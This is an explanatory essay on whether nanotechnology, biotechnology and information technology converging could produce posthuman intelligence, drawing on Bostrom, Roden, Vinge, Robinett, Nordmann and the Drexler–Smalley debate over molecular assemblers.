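# Convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology as a route to posthuman intelligence

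## Posthumans, the converging technologies and the origin of the idea

Since the 1990s, some futurists, officials and philosophers have argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology will produce minds far beyond human ones as they develop together. In this view, artificial intelligence (AI) is only part of the route. People would either change their own brains and bodies until they were no longer human in the ordinary sense, or build successors with tools that none of the three fields could provide alone.

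Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules, which are measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The engineer Eric Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of the 1986 book that brought the word to general readers, defined it by contrast with "bulk technology". Flint-knapping, metal-casting and chip-making all move atoms in vast numbers at once, whereas nanotechnology in his sense handles atoms and molecules individually and precisely. Living cells already contain an example, the ribosome, which builds proteins by moving along a strand of instructions and joining small molecules in the order the strand specifies. Building objects in this way under programmed control is also called molecular manufacturing.

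The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) noted in *Reinventing humanity* that the word "nanotechnology" had also come to be used more loosely, for any technology whose key features measure under 100 nanometres. Ordinary electronics already met this definition, as did particles that carry drugs to particular places in the body. Claims that nanotechnology exists are usually right in this loose sense, but plans to rebuild a brain molecule by molecule depend on nanotechnology in the strict sense.

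Biotechnology uses living cells, or molecules taken from them, to make or alter things. Drexler's example is human insulin made by bacteria, which the drug company Eli Lilly was already selling when he wrote. A machine can build short pieces of DNA in a programmed order, one chemical letter at a time. Enzymes taken from bacteria then join the pieces into a working gene. Bacteria that carry the gene copy it into RNA, and their ribosomes use the RNA to build the human protein. Information technology, the third field, consists of computers, software and networks that store, process and send data. Examples include AI and symbolic mathematics programs, which do a student's algebra.

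In the insulin case, the three fields already depend on one another. A programmed machine synthesises the DNA, and a living cell does the chemistry using natural molecular machines such as the ribosome, which is about 20 nanometres across. Drexler expected the chain to continue, with designed proteins serving as parts of machines that would build circuits far smaller than any chip. Convergence here means that each field supplies tools or parts that the others need, not merely that all three advance in the same decades.

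A 2002 report sponsored by the US government grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology with cognitive science, the study of how people and animals perceive, remember and reason. The initials of the four fields gave the label NBIC. Cognitive science was added because the other three are ways of building and altering things, and anyone who hopes to improve human thinking with them also has to know what in the brain to alter.

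### Two meanings of "posthuman"

Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central" capacity at a level "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" who does not use new technology. The paper lists three such capacities: healthspan, or staying healthy, active and productive; cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as those for music and mathematics; and emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to it. A person still vigorous at 170 but with an ordinary mind would qualify, so posthuman intelligence is only the part of Bostrom's definition that concerns cognition.

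To count as posthuman, a being must exceed the best that present humans can reach. In Bostrom's illustration, someone's memory sharpens, difficult books begin to make sense, and conversation grows wittier, but all of this still falls within the human range. The person becomes posthuman later, when talking with friends in a language descended from English about things that unaugmented people could not think. A drug that raised everybody to the level of the best living mathematician would therefore produce no posthumans. The definition does not restrict the term to biological beings, so a computer program might qualify.

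Bostrom sorted objections to posthumanity into five levels, from "It can't be done" to "We couldn't benefit", and answered only the last two, which concern whether a posthuman life would be good and whether it would be good for us. He set feasibility aside, so the paper describes what a posthuman would be but gives no evidence that one could exist. He also suspected that the word "posthuman" caused more confusion than clarity.

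David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, looked instead at a being's relation to the human world. He observed that humans have never developed apart from their inventions. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people with genes for digesting milk as adults, and long division depends on a number system that earlier generations worked out. Languages, cities, machines and people form one interlocking system, which Roden calls the Wide Human. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domestic animals belong to it because they depend on it and contribute to it.

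He then defined descent so that it need not be biological. A "wide descendant" is anything that some part of the system produces through a technical process, or anything that such a descendant produces. Children with altered genes would count, as would AI programs, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds, which are computer models of particular brains. Under his disconnection thesis, a wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human, so that it can function and reproduce without the human network. Its own wide descendants are then posthuman too.

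Roden left capacities out of his account of the posthuman because a posthuman might lose an ability we prize while gaining one for which we have no concept. He imagined people who think together in some rich medium without language, and who therefore no longer hold beliefs that a sentence can express. It would be odd to call that an enhancement, but such people might be unable to take part in our society, or we in theirs, and they could split off from us much as a new species splits from an old one.

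Bostrom and Roden would disagree about some cases. A woman whose implants made her a far better mathematician than anyone in history would be posthuman for Bostrom, but not for Roden if she still relied on other people to sell her food and service her implants. A colony of rather stupid machines that repaired and copied themselves without human help would be posthuman for Roden but not for Bostrom, although Roden thought beings with less than human abilities were unlikely ever to disconnect. The AI of 2013 failed Roden's test because people had to build, maintain and power it. A vastly more intelligent program would also fail if it ran in a data centre that people maintained.

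Roden treated convergence as one of several possible origins of posthumans. On his account, they might arise through modified biological descent, repeatedly extended AI, synthetic organisms, "a convergence of the above", or some process that nobody has yet imagined. The things that converge in this list are lines of descent, which is a slightly different idea from fields of research supplying one another with tools. He added that we may learn which of the four NBIC fields could bring about a disconnection only when the potential for one is already in prospect. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts for any single route, including convergence. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts about cognition, because a psychologist could measure an extraordinary memory long before its owner left the human system, if the owner ever did.

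The capacity sense is more useful for a question about posthuman intelligence, because disconnection and a gain in intelligence could each happen without the other.

### Intelligence, performance and mind

Many arguments in this area fail because they conflate general intelligence, human-level performance and having a mind. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including unfamiliar ones. Human-level performance is measured by results on a stated task. A pocket calculator, for example, beats everybody at long division but can do almost nothing else. Having a mind, in the sense at issue in debates over machines, means having conscious experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system. A system can have one of these properties without another. A small child has general intelligence but does not perform any task at an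 expert level, and a mouse very probably has conscious experiences but will never do algebra.

The founding texts often mix different senses of intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) anticipated computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a description that includes both experience and ability. Vinge also remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good computer "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence", but this concerns performance on tests made for individuals working unaided. Kurzweil often compared brains and machines in calculations per second, and put one human brain at 10^16 and all human brains together at about 10^26. These figures measure the amount of computing, and a machine could exceed either without having any general ability.

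Vinge saw part of the difficulty when he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be better in some deeper way that he found hard to specify. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. An argument that minds could run faster does not by itself support strong superhumanity. Both kinds might still satisfy Bostrom's definition, since a person who did a century's reasoning in an afternoon would surely exceed the present maximum.

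Claims about consciousness need the most care. Vinge allowed that the great change he predicted might never come if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right about the limits of computers. But an argument that a computer cannot have experiences does not, by itself, show that it cannot out-invent every human being. Nor does a brilliant test result establish that a computer is conscious.

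### From Drexler to GRIN

The idea of runaway intelligence originally concerned only machines. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Drexler's 1986 book added the prospect of controlling matter at the molecular scale. According to Vinge, Drexler also expected superhuman intelligences soon and thought people could confine them and use their results safely, which Vinge did not believe.

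Vinge presented his own paper in March 1993 at a symposium under the sponsorship of NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and our models of the future stop working. Good had one road to it in view, and Vinge had four:

- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
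- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

He thought progress on the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. Based on the hardware trend, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that raising the intelligence of existing humans, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably an easier route than AI.

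Later writers on convergence owe a lot to this list, but their reasoning differs from Vinge's. His four routes are alternatives, any one of which would be enough, and he said that having several was a further reason for confidence. Convergence in the strict sense makes the fields depend on one another, and a route that needs several things to succeed is less likely to work than any one of them alone. Nanotechnology is not among the four routes. The closest the paper comes to the later idea is Vinge's remark that advances in AI would often be useful in intelligence amplification, and vice versa.

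The idea got its name and official backing at a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce organised at the foundation's offices in Virginia on 3 and 4 December 2001. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both of the foundation, edited the workshop's report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which appeared in 2002. More NBIC workshops followed, and in 2004 the New York Academy of Sciences published *The Coevolution of Human Potential and Converging Technologies*.

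The American journal The New Atlantis was critical of the report. *Carried Away with Convergence* compared its tone to that of a 1950s magazine foretelling the wonders of the year 2000, and described it as "a collection of various and unrelated statements" from the symposium. The journal was hostile, but its description affects how much authority the report has. The separate contributions record what particular participants hoped for, and it would be a mistake to quote any one of them as the considered position of the US government. The aim in the title, improved human performance, is also much more modest than a posthuman in Bostrom's sense, since better glasses also improve human performance.

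Two popular versions came out in 2005. Kurzweil wrote of three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). The journalist Joel Garreau (2005), in the prologue to *Radical Evolution*, listed four technologies, genetic, robotic, information and nano (GRIN), and described them as intermingling and feeding on one another. He thought they were new because they would alter our minds, memories and metabolisms, whereas fire, farming, telephones and antibiotics had altered our surroundings. In a scenario that he said was not a prediction, he imagined a law student about fifteen years in the future whose "Enhanced" classmates read books in minutes, remember everything, go a week without sleep and exchange thoughts with no visible equipment.

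### Where AI belongs

NBIC, GNR and GRIN put AI in different places, though they look like three names for one thing. NBIC treats AI as part of information technology, while in GNR it is most of what the R stands for. By "robotic" Kurzweil mainly meant "artificial intelligence in all its variations", rather than machines with arms and legs, and he ranked it as the most profound of his three revolutions. He wrote that nanotechnology is powerful but not necessarily intelligent. He rated genetics lower still, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that biology, however well we tune it, could never match what engineers will be able to build.

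One of the best-known advocates of convergence gave AI the leading part, so the slogan "convergence, not AI alone" cannot mean convergence without AI. People have used it to make at least two claims about what has to be added to AI. The first is that software will not exceed human intelligence until other fields provide something it lacks, such as molecular-scale hardware or a detailed scan of a working brain. Kurzweil took both seriously as ways in which nanotechnology might lead to AI of that power, while allowing that AI might come first and solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology. The second is that software might well exceed human intelligence unaided, but people could not become posthuman without biology and very small devices, because somebody would have to change their brains or connect them to something.

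If a program on ordinary chips surpassed human beings across the board, it would refute the claim that AI needs nanotechnology to do so, but it would leave the other claim standing, because no human being would be any more intelligent. Kurzweil blurred this difference by arguing that machine intelligence "should still be considered human", since it derives wholly from a civilisation of humans and machines. Roden starts from much the same fact but does not draw that conclusion, because on his account a descendant of humanity can stop being human. If the machines we make count as human, AI alone would be enough to carry humanity past its present limits. Otherwise, the combined route has a task that AI cannot complete merely by becoming more intelligent.

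## Why convergence was expected to produce posthumans

Advocates gave the three technologies a joint task: changing human beings, and not just the machines around them. None of these advocates wrote out the whole argument for thinking the combination could do it, but their texts from the 1990s and 2000s supply five premises between them:

1. Living and artificial things consist of the same building blocks at the nanoscale.
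2. Tools that work at that scale will let people measure neurons and alter them.
3. With enough measurement, people can fully understand the brain.
4. People can copy, extend or redesign whatever they fully understand.
5. The improved minds will go on improving minds.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Roco and Bainbridge's overview in their 2002 report. Warren Robinett, a designer of video games and virtual-reality systems, argued for premises 3 and 4 in *The Consequences of Fully Understanding the Brain*, a chapter of the same report. Premise 5 is also in Robinett's chapter, but Vinge had given a fuller version in 1993.

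### Shared building blocks and new tools

Roco and Bainbridge based convergence on four principles. One was material unity at the nanoscale, meaning that atoms form molecules and larger structures by the same rules in neurons and computer components. Another was that new instruments, methods and materials appear where the fields meet. They also held that scientists can now use mathematics and computing to treat brains, societies and research itself as hierarchical systems, in which small parts make up larger ones at each level. The last principle was that combining the technologies can improve human performance.

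A reader could accept all four claims and still expect no posthumans. Premise 1 follows from material unity, premise 2 follows from the new tools, and the discussion of hierarchies gives some support to premise 3. The step beyond the human range needs a separate argument.

The claim about shared building blocks is true, but some writers have inferred too much from it. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Daniel McIntosh (2010) wrote that nobody can tell living from nonliving systems at the nanometre scale, then said in the next sentence that people can restructure the body, including the brain and mind. That skips the three premises in between. A carbon atom is the same in a neuron as in a pencil, but the neuron works because of an arrangement that a body took years to grow. In *Knots and Strands*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) called the view of nature behind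 such reasoning "thin". In this view, nature is an engineer who assembles organisms from atoms. Because the view relies only on the laws of physics, it rules out hardly anything that people might want to build.

The parts of a neuron that carry its signals are molecules, and the gap between two neurons at a typical synapse is about 20 nanometres wide. Nanotechnology is part of the argument because instruments of a similar size might record from those parts or change them without killing the cell.

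### Robinett's chapter

Robinett began by asking how memory, learning, language and emotion work at every level, from the whole organism down to single molecules. He thought a complete answer would be a "wiring diagram" of the brain and an account of how each component works, down to the ion channels, through which charged atoms enter and leave a cell. The questions belong to cognitive science, and he looked to nanotechnology, biochemistry and computers for the tools to answer them.

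He then listed what such knowledge would allow, starting with modest extensions of what people could already do in 2002. Telephones already let people hear and speak at a distance, and he expected sight and touch to follow. Artificial eyes might detect radioactivity, once surgeons could connect them to the optic nerve. Extra memory might plug into the brain like a memory card into a computer, if scientists first learned where and in what form the brain stores memories.

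He also described a cruder sort of memory, a video recording of one's entire life, and calculated how much space it would take up. A life of 3 × 10^9 seconds (about 95 years), recorded at 10^9 bits per second, comes to 3 × 10^18 bits. If each bit takes up 300 cubic nanometres, the recording fills 9 × 10^20 cubic nanometres, slightly less than one cubic centimetre. The arithmetic is correct, and nanotechnology and information technology would together achieve something neither could alone. But such a recording is closer to a diary than to a better memory, and making one requires no knowledge of the brain. Plug-in memory is the kind that might make somebody more intelligent, and nobody can calculate its size without knowing how the brain stores memories.

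Mind transfer requires much more. Robinett asked readers to imagine that scientists fully understood the brain and could extract the data describing a person's knowledge and character. The mind could then run on other hardware, as old video games run on newer machines. The person could keep a backup in case of death, learn by loading a file, and replace neurons that work in milliseconds with electronics that work in nanoseconds, a million times faster. Minds that exchanged large pieces of knowledge over fast connections might stop being separate people.

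The list ends with self-directed evolution. If a mind is a program with its data, and people control both the program and the hardware, they can change either as they see fit. Robinett asked what intelligence would become when "freed from the limits of the human meat-machine" and what goals it would then choose, but he did not claim to know. McIntosh, who quotes the phrase, imagines a team of our distant ancestors told to design their own successors. They might have asked for bigger bodies, more strength and better climbing, and might never have thought of language. This is a good reason to doubt that self-directed evolution would produce what its directors intended, though it might still change them greatly.

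Sorted by field, the chain needs roughly the following:

| Step | Nanotechnology | Biotechnology | Information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and alter neurons | Probes small enough to reach single cells and synapses | Knowledge of the molecules there, and ways to keep tissue healthy around a probe | Storage for the recordings |
| Understand the brain | Finer measurements | An account of how genes and proteins build a brain and run it | Models to test against the measurements |
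| Extend or copy a mind | Dense memory and very small hardware | Working connections between devices and nerves | Software that can run the copy |
| Continue the process | Better hardware | Nothing further, for a mind that has left its body | Changes to the mind's own program |

Biotechnology does essential work early in this chain and drops out at the end. Robinett's posthumans would use biology to leave biology behind.

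Two of Robinett's inferences need more support than he gave them. A general theory of memory would explain how brains store things, but mind transfer also requires a way to read out the contents of a particular brain. Copying a brain might not require fully understanding it, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page of Sanskrit. Redesigning one does seem to require understanding, because anyone who alters a working brain without knowing how it works is more likely to damage it than improve it. Premise 4 therefore combines copying, which depends mainly on measurement, with redesign, which also depends on a theory. Robinett assumed that the measurements were feasible and that knowledge of the parts would be enough to explain intelligence, but both assumptions are open to dispute.

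Vinge supplied the reasoning for premise 5. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he wrote, progress will speed up, and he saw no reason why it should not include making "still more intelligent entities" in even less time. He compared this to the arrival of human thought. Natural selection must test each adaptation in the world, whereas people can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these trials faster still would surpass us by as much as we surpass other animals. The analogy supports faster thinking better than faster building, because an improved mind that wanted to improve a living brain would still have to wait for tissue to grow and wounds to heal.

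### Vinge's case for starting with people

Vinge thought amplification was an easier route than "pure AI" because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. This argument does not depend on premise 3. Building a mind from nothing requires first finding out what people are and then making a machine that is all of that, whereas someone improving a mind starts with one that works and can add to it without understanding much about how it works.

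He looked to biology for precedents, and admitted that they were partly conjecture. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to a more primitive system based on crystal growth, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms are the main force driving evolution. In this pattern, the new form grows out of the old one.

Most of the projects Vinge proposed involved no surgery. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a program. He also wanted decision software that took guidance from its users as well as guiding them, and local networks that would make a team of people more effective than its individual members. He thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might lead to the singularity first.

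The argument weakens as the amplification grows. Vinge thought a slow connection to the brain, at perhaps 100 bits per second, might not need precise placement, because people are flexible learners. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but engineers would then have to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes exactly. Adding the new channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. At that point amplification loses its head start over AI, and engineers face much the same question about what we really are that made AI look hard. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming, beginning with animals. If people ever did this to human embryos, each improved generation would take as long as a child takes to grow up, which is hard to reconcile with the ever-shorter intervals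 of premise 5.

Vinge's belief that biology is the easier place to start is compatible with Moravec's belief that biology could never match future engineering, because an easier start is little guide to how far an approach can go. Evolution solved its problems within limits, such as the size of a skull at birth and the energy a body can spare for thinking, and anyone who builds on its solutions inherits some of those limits.

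### Necessary, sufficient or distinctive

"Convergence will produce posthumans" can mean three things:

- **Convergence is necessary.** There will be no posthumans unless the technologies combine.
- **Convergence is sufficient.** The combination would be enough, although some other route might be enough too.
- **Convergence is distinctive.** The combination would produce a kind of posthuman that AI alone would not.

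The claim that convergence is necessary has the least support. Robinett explained what people could do if they fully understood the brain, but this doesn't show that no other route would work. Vinge's list of alternative routes contradicts the claim, and under Bostrom's definition, a sufficiently capable program on ordinary chips would refute it. An advocate could reply that ordinary chips already count as nanotechnology in the loose sense of the word, but then every computer would depend partly on convergence, and the claim would no longer predict anything.

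If all five premises were true, they would establish that convergence is sufficient to produce posthumans. AI could arrive first and do far more without making that claim false, though the claim might then be unimportant.

The claim of distinctiveness is easier to defend, since a changed person might become posthuman and remember having been human. Vinge wrote that people's most extravagant hope would be that "humans themselves would become their own successors", with knowledge of their roots tempering whatever injustice occurred. He had hoped to conclude that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but found that he could not. He thought amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He also wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for thousands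 of years could have with the person it used to be.

AI alone would not change anybody, almost by definition. The main question is whether people can be changed enough, which depends much more on premises 2 and 4 than on the others. Doctors have used many drugs successfully before anyone knew how they worked, so trial and error might also produce some improvements to the brain. An improved person would not have to improve anyone else to count as posthuman.

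### A chain of steps and a choice of routes

The chance of posthumans depends heavily on whether every premise must hold or any one of several routes would be enough, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that posthumans require all five premises to hold, and that each independently has a 70% chance. The chance that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Now suppose instead that there are three independent routes, any one of which would be enough, and that each has only a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%.

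The calculation supports Vinge's confidence in having several routes. Robinett's argument is a chain of steps. In practice, however, the routes share causes, and so do the steps. Three of Vinge's four routes depended on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware progress would have delayed all three. In Robinett's chain, tools good enough to alter neurons would also help scientists understand them.

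Common causes make the whole chain more likely to succeed, but they make it less likely that at least one of the separate routes will. Suppose, again only for illustration, that good molecular tools have an even chance of arriving. If they arrive, each step in the chain has a 90% chance of success and each separate route has a 35% chance. If they do not, the chances are 50% and 5%. The averages are still 70% and 20%, but all five steps now succeed 31% of the time, and at least one of the three routes succeeds 43% of the time. If all the steps and routes succeeded or failed together, the number of each would not affect the odds.

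| Illustrative case | Independent | Partly dependent | Wholly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five required steps, 70% each | 17% | 31% | 70% |
| Three alternative routes, 20% each | 49% | 43% | 20% |

The 17% can also be correct without assuming independence, if each 70% is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. People who multiply probabilities often fail to say whether those probabilities are conditional, and the gap between 17% and 70% is large enough to determine whether anyone should take the idea seriously.

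The early benefits can also be likely even if the whole chain of advances is not. Artificial eyes, for example, would be worth having even if nobody ever copied a mind.

### When "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argued that much of the discussion went wrong before anyone had estimated a probability. A typical sentence begins by supposing that people could extend life indefinitely, or that a machine could read thoughts, and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, such as a right of access or a threat to privacy. By the end, the writer is treating a mere possibility as inevitable, which Nordmann called "foreshortening the conditional". His most extreme example concerned immortality. If we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

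Nordmann's best evidence came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, devices that exchange signals between a brain and a computer. Paralysed patients had used such devices to spell at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020, assuming "a similar rate of progress". But if patients had gained the same number of bits each year, they would have reached only about 170 bits a minute by then, or some 22 letters. The forecast requires compound growth, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The minutes contained no reason to expect such growth in spelling by brain signal. Nordmann also doubted that any trend led from selecting letters by concentration to transmitting thoughts, since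 a thought has meaning and may not be an object with a location in the brain.

The habit of treating a possibility as a given continued after it was criticized. In 2010 McIntosh wrote that the NBIC technologies raised "the immediate possibility" of a transhuman era, in which people change themselves by design. In the next paragraph he thought it safe to assume that the "transition through a transhuman era will not be smooth". Robinett was more careful and kept even the wildest items on his list conditional.

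In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann objected that this was an attempt to get from "nobody can rule it out" to "we must take it seriously". He was right as a general rule, because many things can't be ruled out, but on AI Bostrom gave the better advice, and his claim has held up better than Nordmann expected.

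Nordmann's more lasting contribution is a distinction between physical possibility, which covers everything that does not contradict the laws of nature, and technical possibility, which covers only what people can build. Premise 1 concerns physical possibility, but premises 2 and 4 require technical possibility, which evidence of physical possibility alone cannot establish.

Nordmann also disputed a claim often made by supporters of enhancement, that farming, plumbing and clothes had always been attempts to transcend our nature. He replied that these inventions adapt the world to people who remain as limited as before. A lever, for example, lets a weak person move a heavy stone without making the person any stronger. If he is right, the long record of useful inventions is no evidence that the next ones will transform their users.

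### The American and European reports

The same dispute had already appeared in official reports. In 2004 a European expert group answered the American NBIC report with *Converging Technologies – Shaping the Future of European Societies*. Nordmann had coordinated the European report, as the physicist Richard Jones mentioned in his blog post *Against nanoethics*, so he was not a neutral observer of the two.

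Nordmann summarised the American report's credo as the need for technological innovation to realise human potential, and the European report's as the need for social innovation to realise the potential of technology. In the American view, convergence is already under way and continues a very old trend, so governments can only steer it or prepare for it. In the European view, technologies converge only when people choose a common goal and the technologies begin to enable one another to reach it. These need not be the four NBIC technologies. The goals Nordmann mentioned were clean water, active ageing and an information society, and improved human performance could in principle be another.

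By the European definition, convergence produces posthumans only if somebody decides that it should. People had to choose to fund every project in these fields, so the fields are not converging by themselves. It is harder to say whether anyone could decide against it. Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that another gets it first. McIntosh applied the same reasoning to human enhancement, comparing it to an arms race in which each side's precautions alarm the other. Such competition could override a public agenda, but it cannot make a technology work, so it supports a forecast only where the technical premises already hold.

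### Roache's defence of speculation

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not waste on incredible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, even if it is not the most current or most likely problem. In her view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for a bad enough outcome even when it is improbable. A later article, *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, drew on the history of environmental ethics to add that speculation can reveal values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

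Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, conceded that thought experiments are part of ethics but stressed that other work was being neglected. Ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts that no machine could read, while few looked at deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat Parkinson's disease and can also alter mood or even personality. Nordmann and Rip also questioned the expectation that measurement leads to understanding. Sensors and imaging had improved rapidly, but visions of brain implants assumed equally rapid progress in linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology, which tend to advance much more slowly.

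Roache could accept the complaint about opportunity costs, because it is itself a form of cost-benefit reasoning. Roache and Nordmann disagree over whether anyone can do the calculation. Roache's method needs at least a rough probability for each remote outcome, and Nordmann complained that people had been describing the outcomes without giving the probabilities. The philosopher Armin Grunwald later took up the dispute by asking what ethicists can know about the assumptions behind their forecasts.

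In *Against nanoethics*, Jones passed on Nordmann's suggestions for testing these expectations. Nordmann wanted scientists to examine the American report's naive assumptions about thought and cognition, historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, and an academy of sciences to say whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility.

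## What nanotechnology would have to supply

Robinett's chain of steps needs very dense computing hardware and probes that can work inside a living brain. Kurzweil's version also needs robots small enough to work there, and a way to build them by the billion.

Chip makers have improved hardware for decades without needing to place individual atoms. On his blog, Soft Machines, Jones wrote in December 2025 that computing power grew by about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, as components shrank. Shrinking has since slowed, and more of the recent gains have come from software, specialised designs and better chip packaging. Components could still get smaller. Robinett's memory, at 300 cubic nanometres per bit, would need cells just under 7 nanometres wide, and physicists have already made single-atom transistors.

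The robots are a harder problem. Kurzweil wanted nanobots, robots about the size of a cell or smaller, to travel through the bloodstream and repair the body cell by cell. He also wanted them to scan brains and connect those brains to computers. A cube of diamond one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide contains about 176 billion carbon atoms, so nobody could build such robots in useful numbers without a very fast automatic process, and Drexler proposed one.

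### From reactive molecules to factories

Chemists normally mix their ingredients and let heat knock the molecules together at every angle. Drexler wanted machines to do the aiming. He set out the idea again in an exchange of letters published with an introduction by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The process has roughly these steps:

1. A tool carries a small reactive group of atoms, such as a pair of carbons, bonded to its tip.
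2. A programmed arm brings the group to a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it forms a new bond.
3. The arm pulls back, the bond to the tool breaks, and the atoms stay behind.
4. The machine reloads the tool and repeats the operation elsewhere.
5. Conveyors carry the finished parts to larger arms, which join them into larger parts, and so on up to products people can see and handle.
6. Some of the products are more factories.

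The first four steps are called mechanosynthesis, and a device that carries them out is an assembler. The assemblers Drexler described in 1986 could copy themselves. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories that contained no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots," though one factory could still build another.

A moving part made a million times smaller but travelling at the same speed has a millionth of the distance to cover, so it can finish a million times as many strokes each second. Drexler calculated that a well-chosen reaction could run millions of times a second. A single arm performing one million operations a second, handling two atoms in each, would complete a diamond cube one micrometre wide in about a day. At one operation an hour, it would need ten million years. Even the fast arm makes only one cube a day, so the plan depends on factories that can build more factories.

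Drexler's evidence that molecular machines are possible came from biology. Ribosomes build proteins, some of which become parts of new ribosomes. At a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, written up by the physicist Philip Moriarty and others, a speaker also cited the T4 bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) and ATP synthase (the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel). The speaker called them a "tremendous existence proof" and asked whether they also proved that Drexler's version was feasible. They do not, because the molecular machines in cells build others in warm water from floppy materials, while Drexler's would be dry and rigid. Jones described Drexler's approach in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) as essentially mechanical, with tiny cogs and gears made from hard materials such as diamond.

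### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quoted the phrase in its reply.

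Smalley saw two problems. An arm that controls one atom during a reaction must also control the atoms around it, which takes several fingers. These fingers are too fat, because they are themselves made of atoms and would not all fit into a space about a nanometre wide. They are also too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that no one had proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, and so would assemblers. The atoms in a reacting molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place. Drexler was right on this point, and Smalley mostly dropped the argument about fingers.

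Smalley's next objection was better: if an assembler works like an enzyme, where does it get its enzymes, and how does it notice when one is damaged? He argued that enzymes work in water, and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel or copper. He asked Drexler to describe any other chemistry he had in mind that was as selective as an enzyme but worked without water.

Drexler replied that his factories would position molecules mechanically instead of relying on a solvent, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley found this evasive. Pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

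By the end they disagreed about the length of a list, which they could not settle by letter. Drexler had general principles and calculations but no laboratory result. Smalley had a chemist's experience of reactions going wrong, which is evidence of difficulty but far from proof of impossibility.

### The review of 2006

Meanwhile, the US Congress had asked for an official opinion on whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, examined the question and chose to consider Drexler's more ambitious systems too. Its findings appear in the council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a longer review.

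In self-assembly, heat jostles the parts until they settle into a stable arrangement. The bacterial ribosome, with about 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA, can assemble itself in a test tube under the right conditions. The committee judged the method good enough for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. In more complex devices, errors accumulate because simple self-assembly has no way to correct them. If one joint in a thousand goes wrong, about 37% of objects with a thousand joints will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with ten thousand joints. Cells and factories avoid this by sorting parts and rejecting bad ones along the way.

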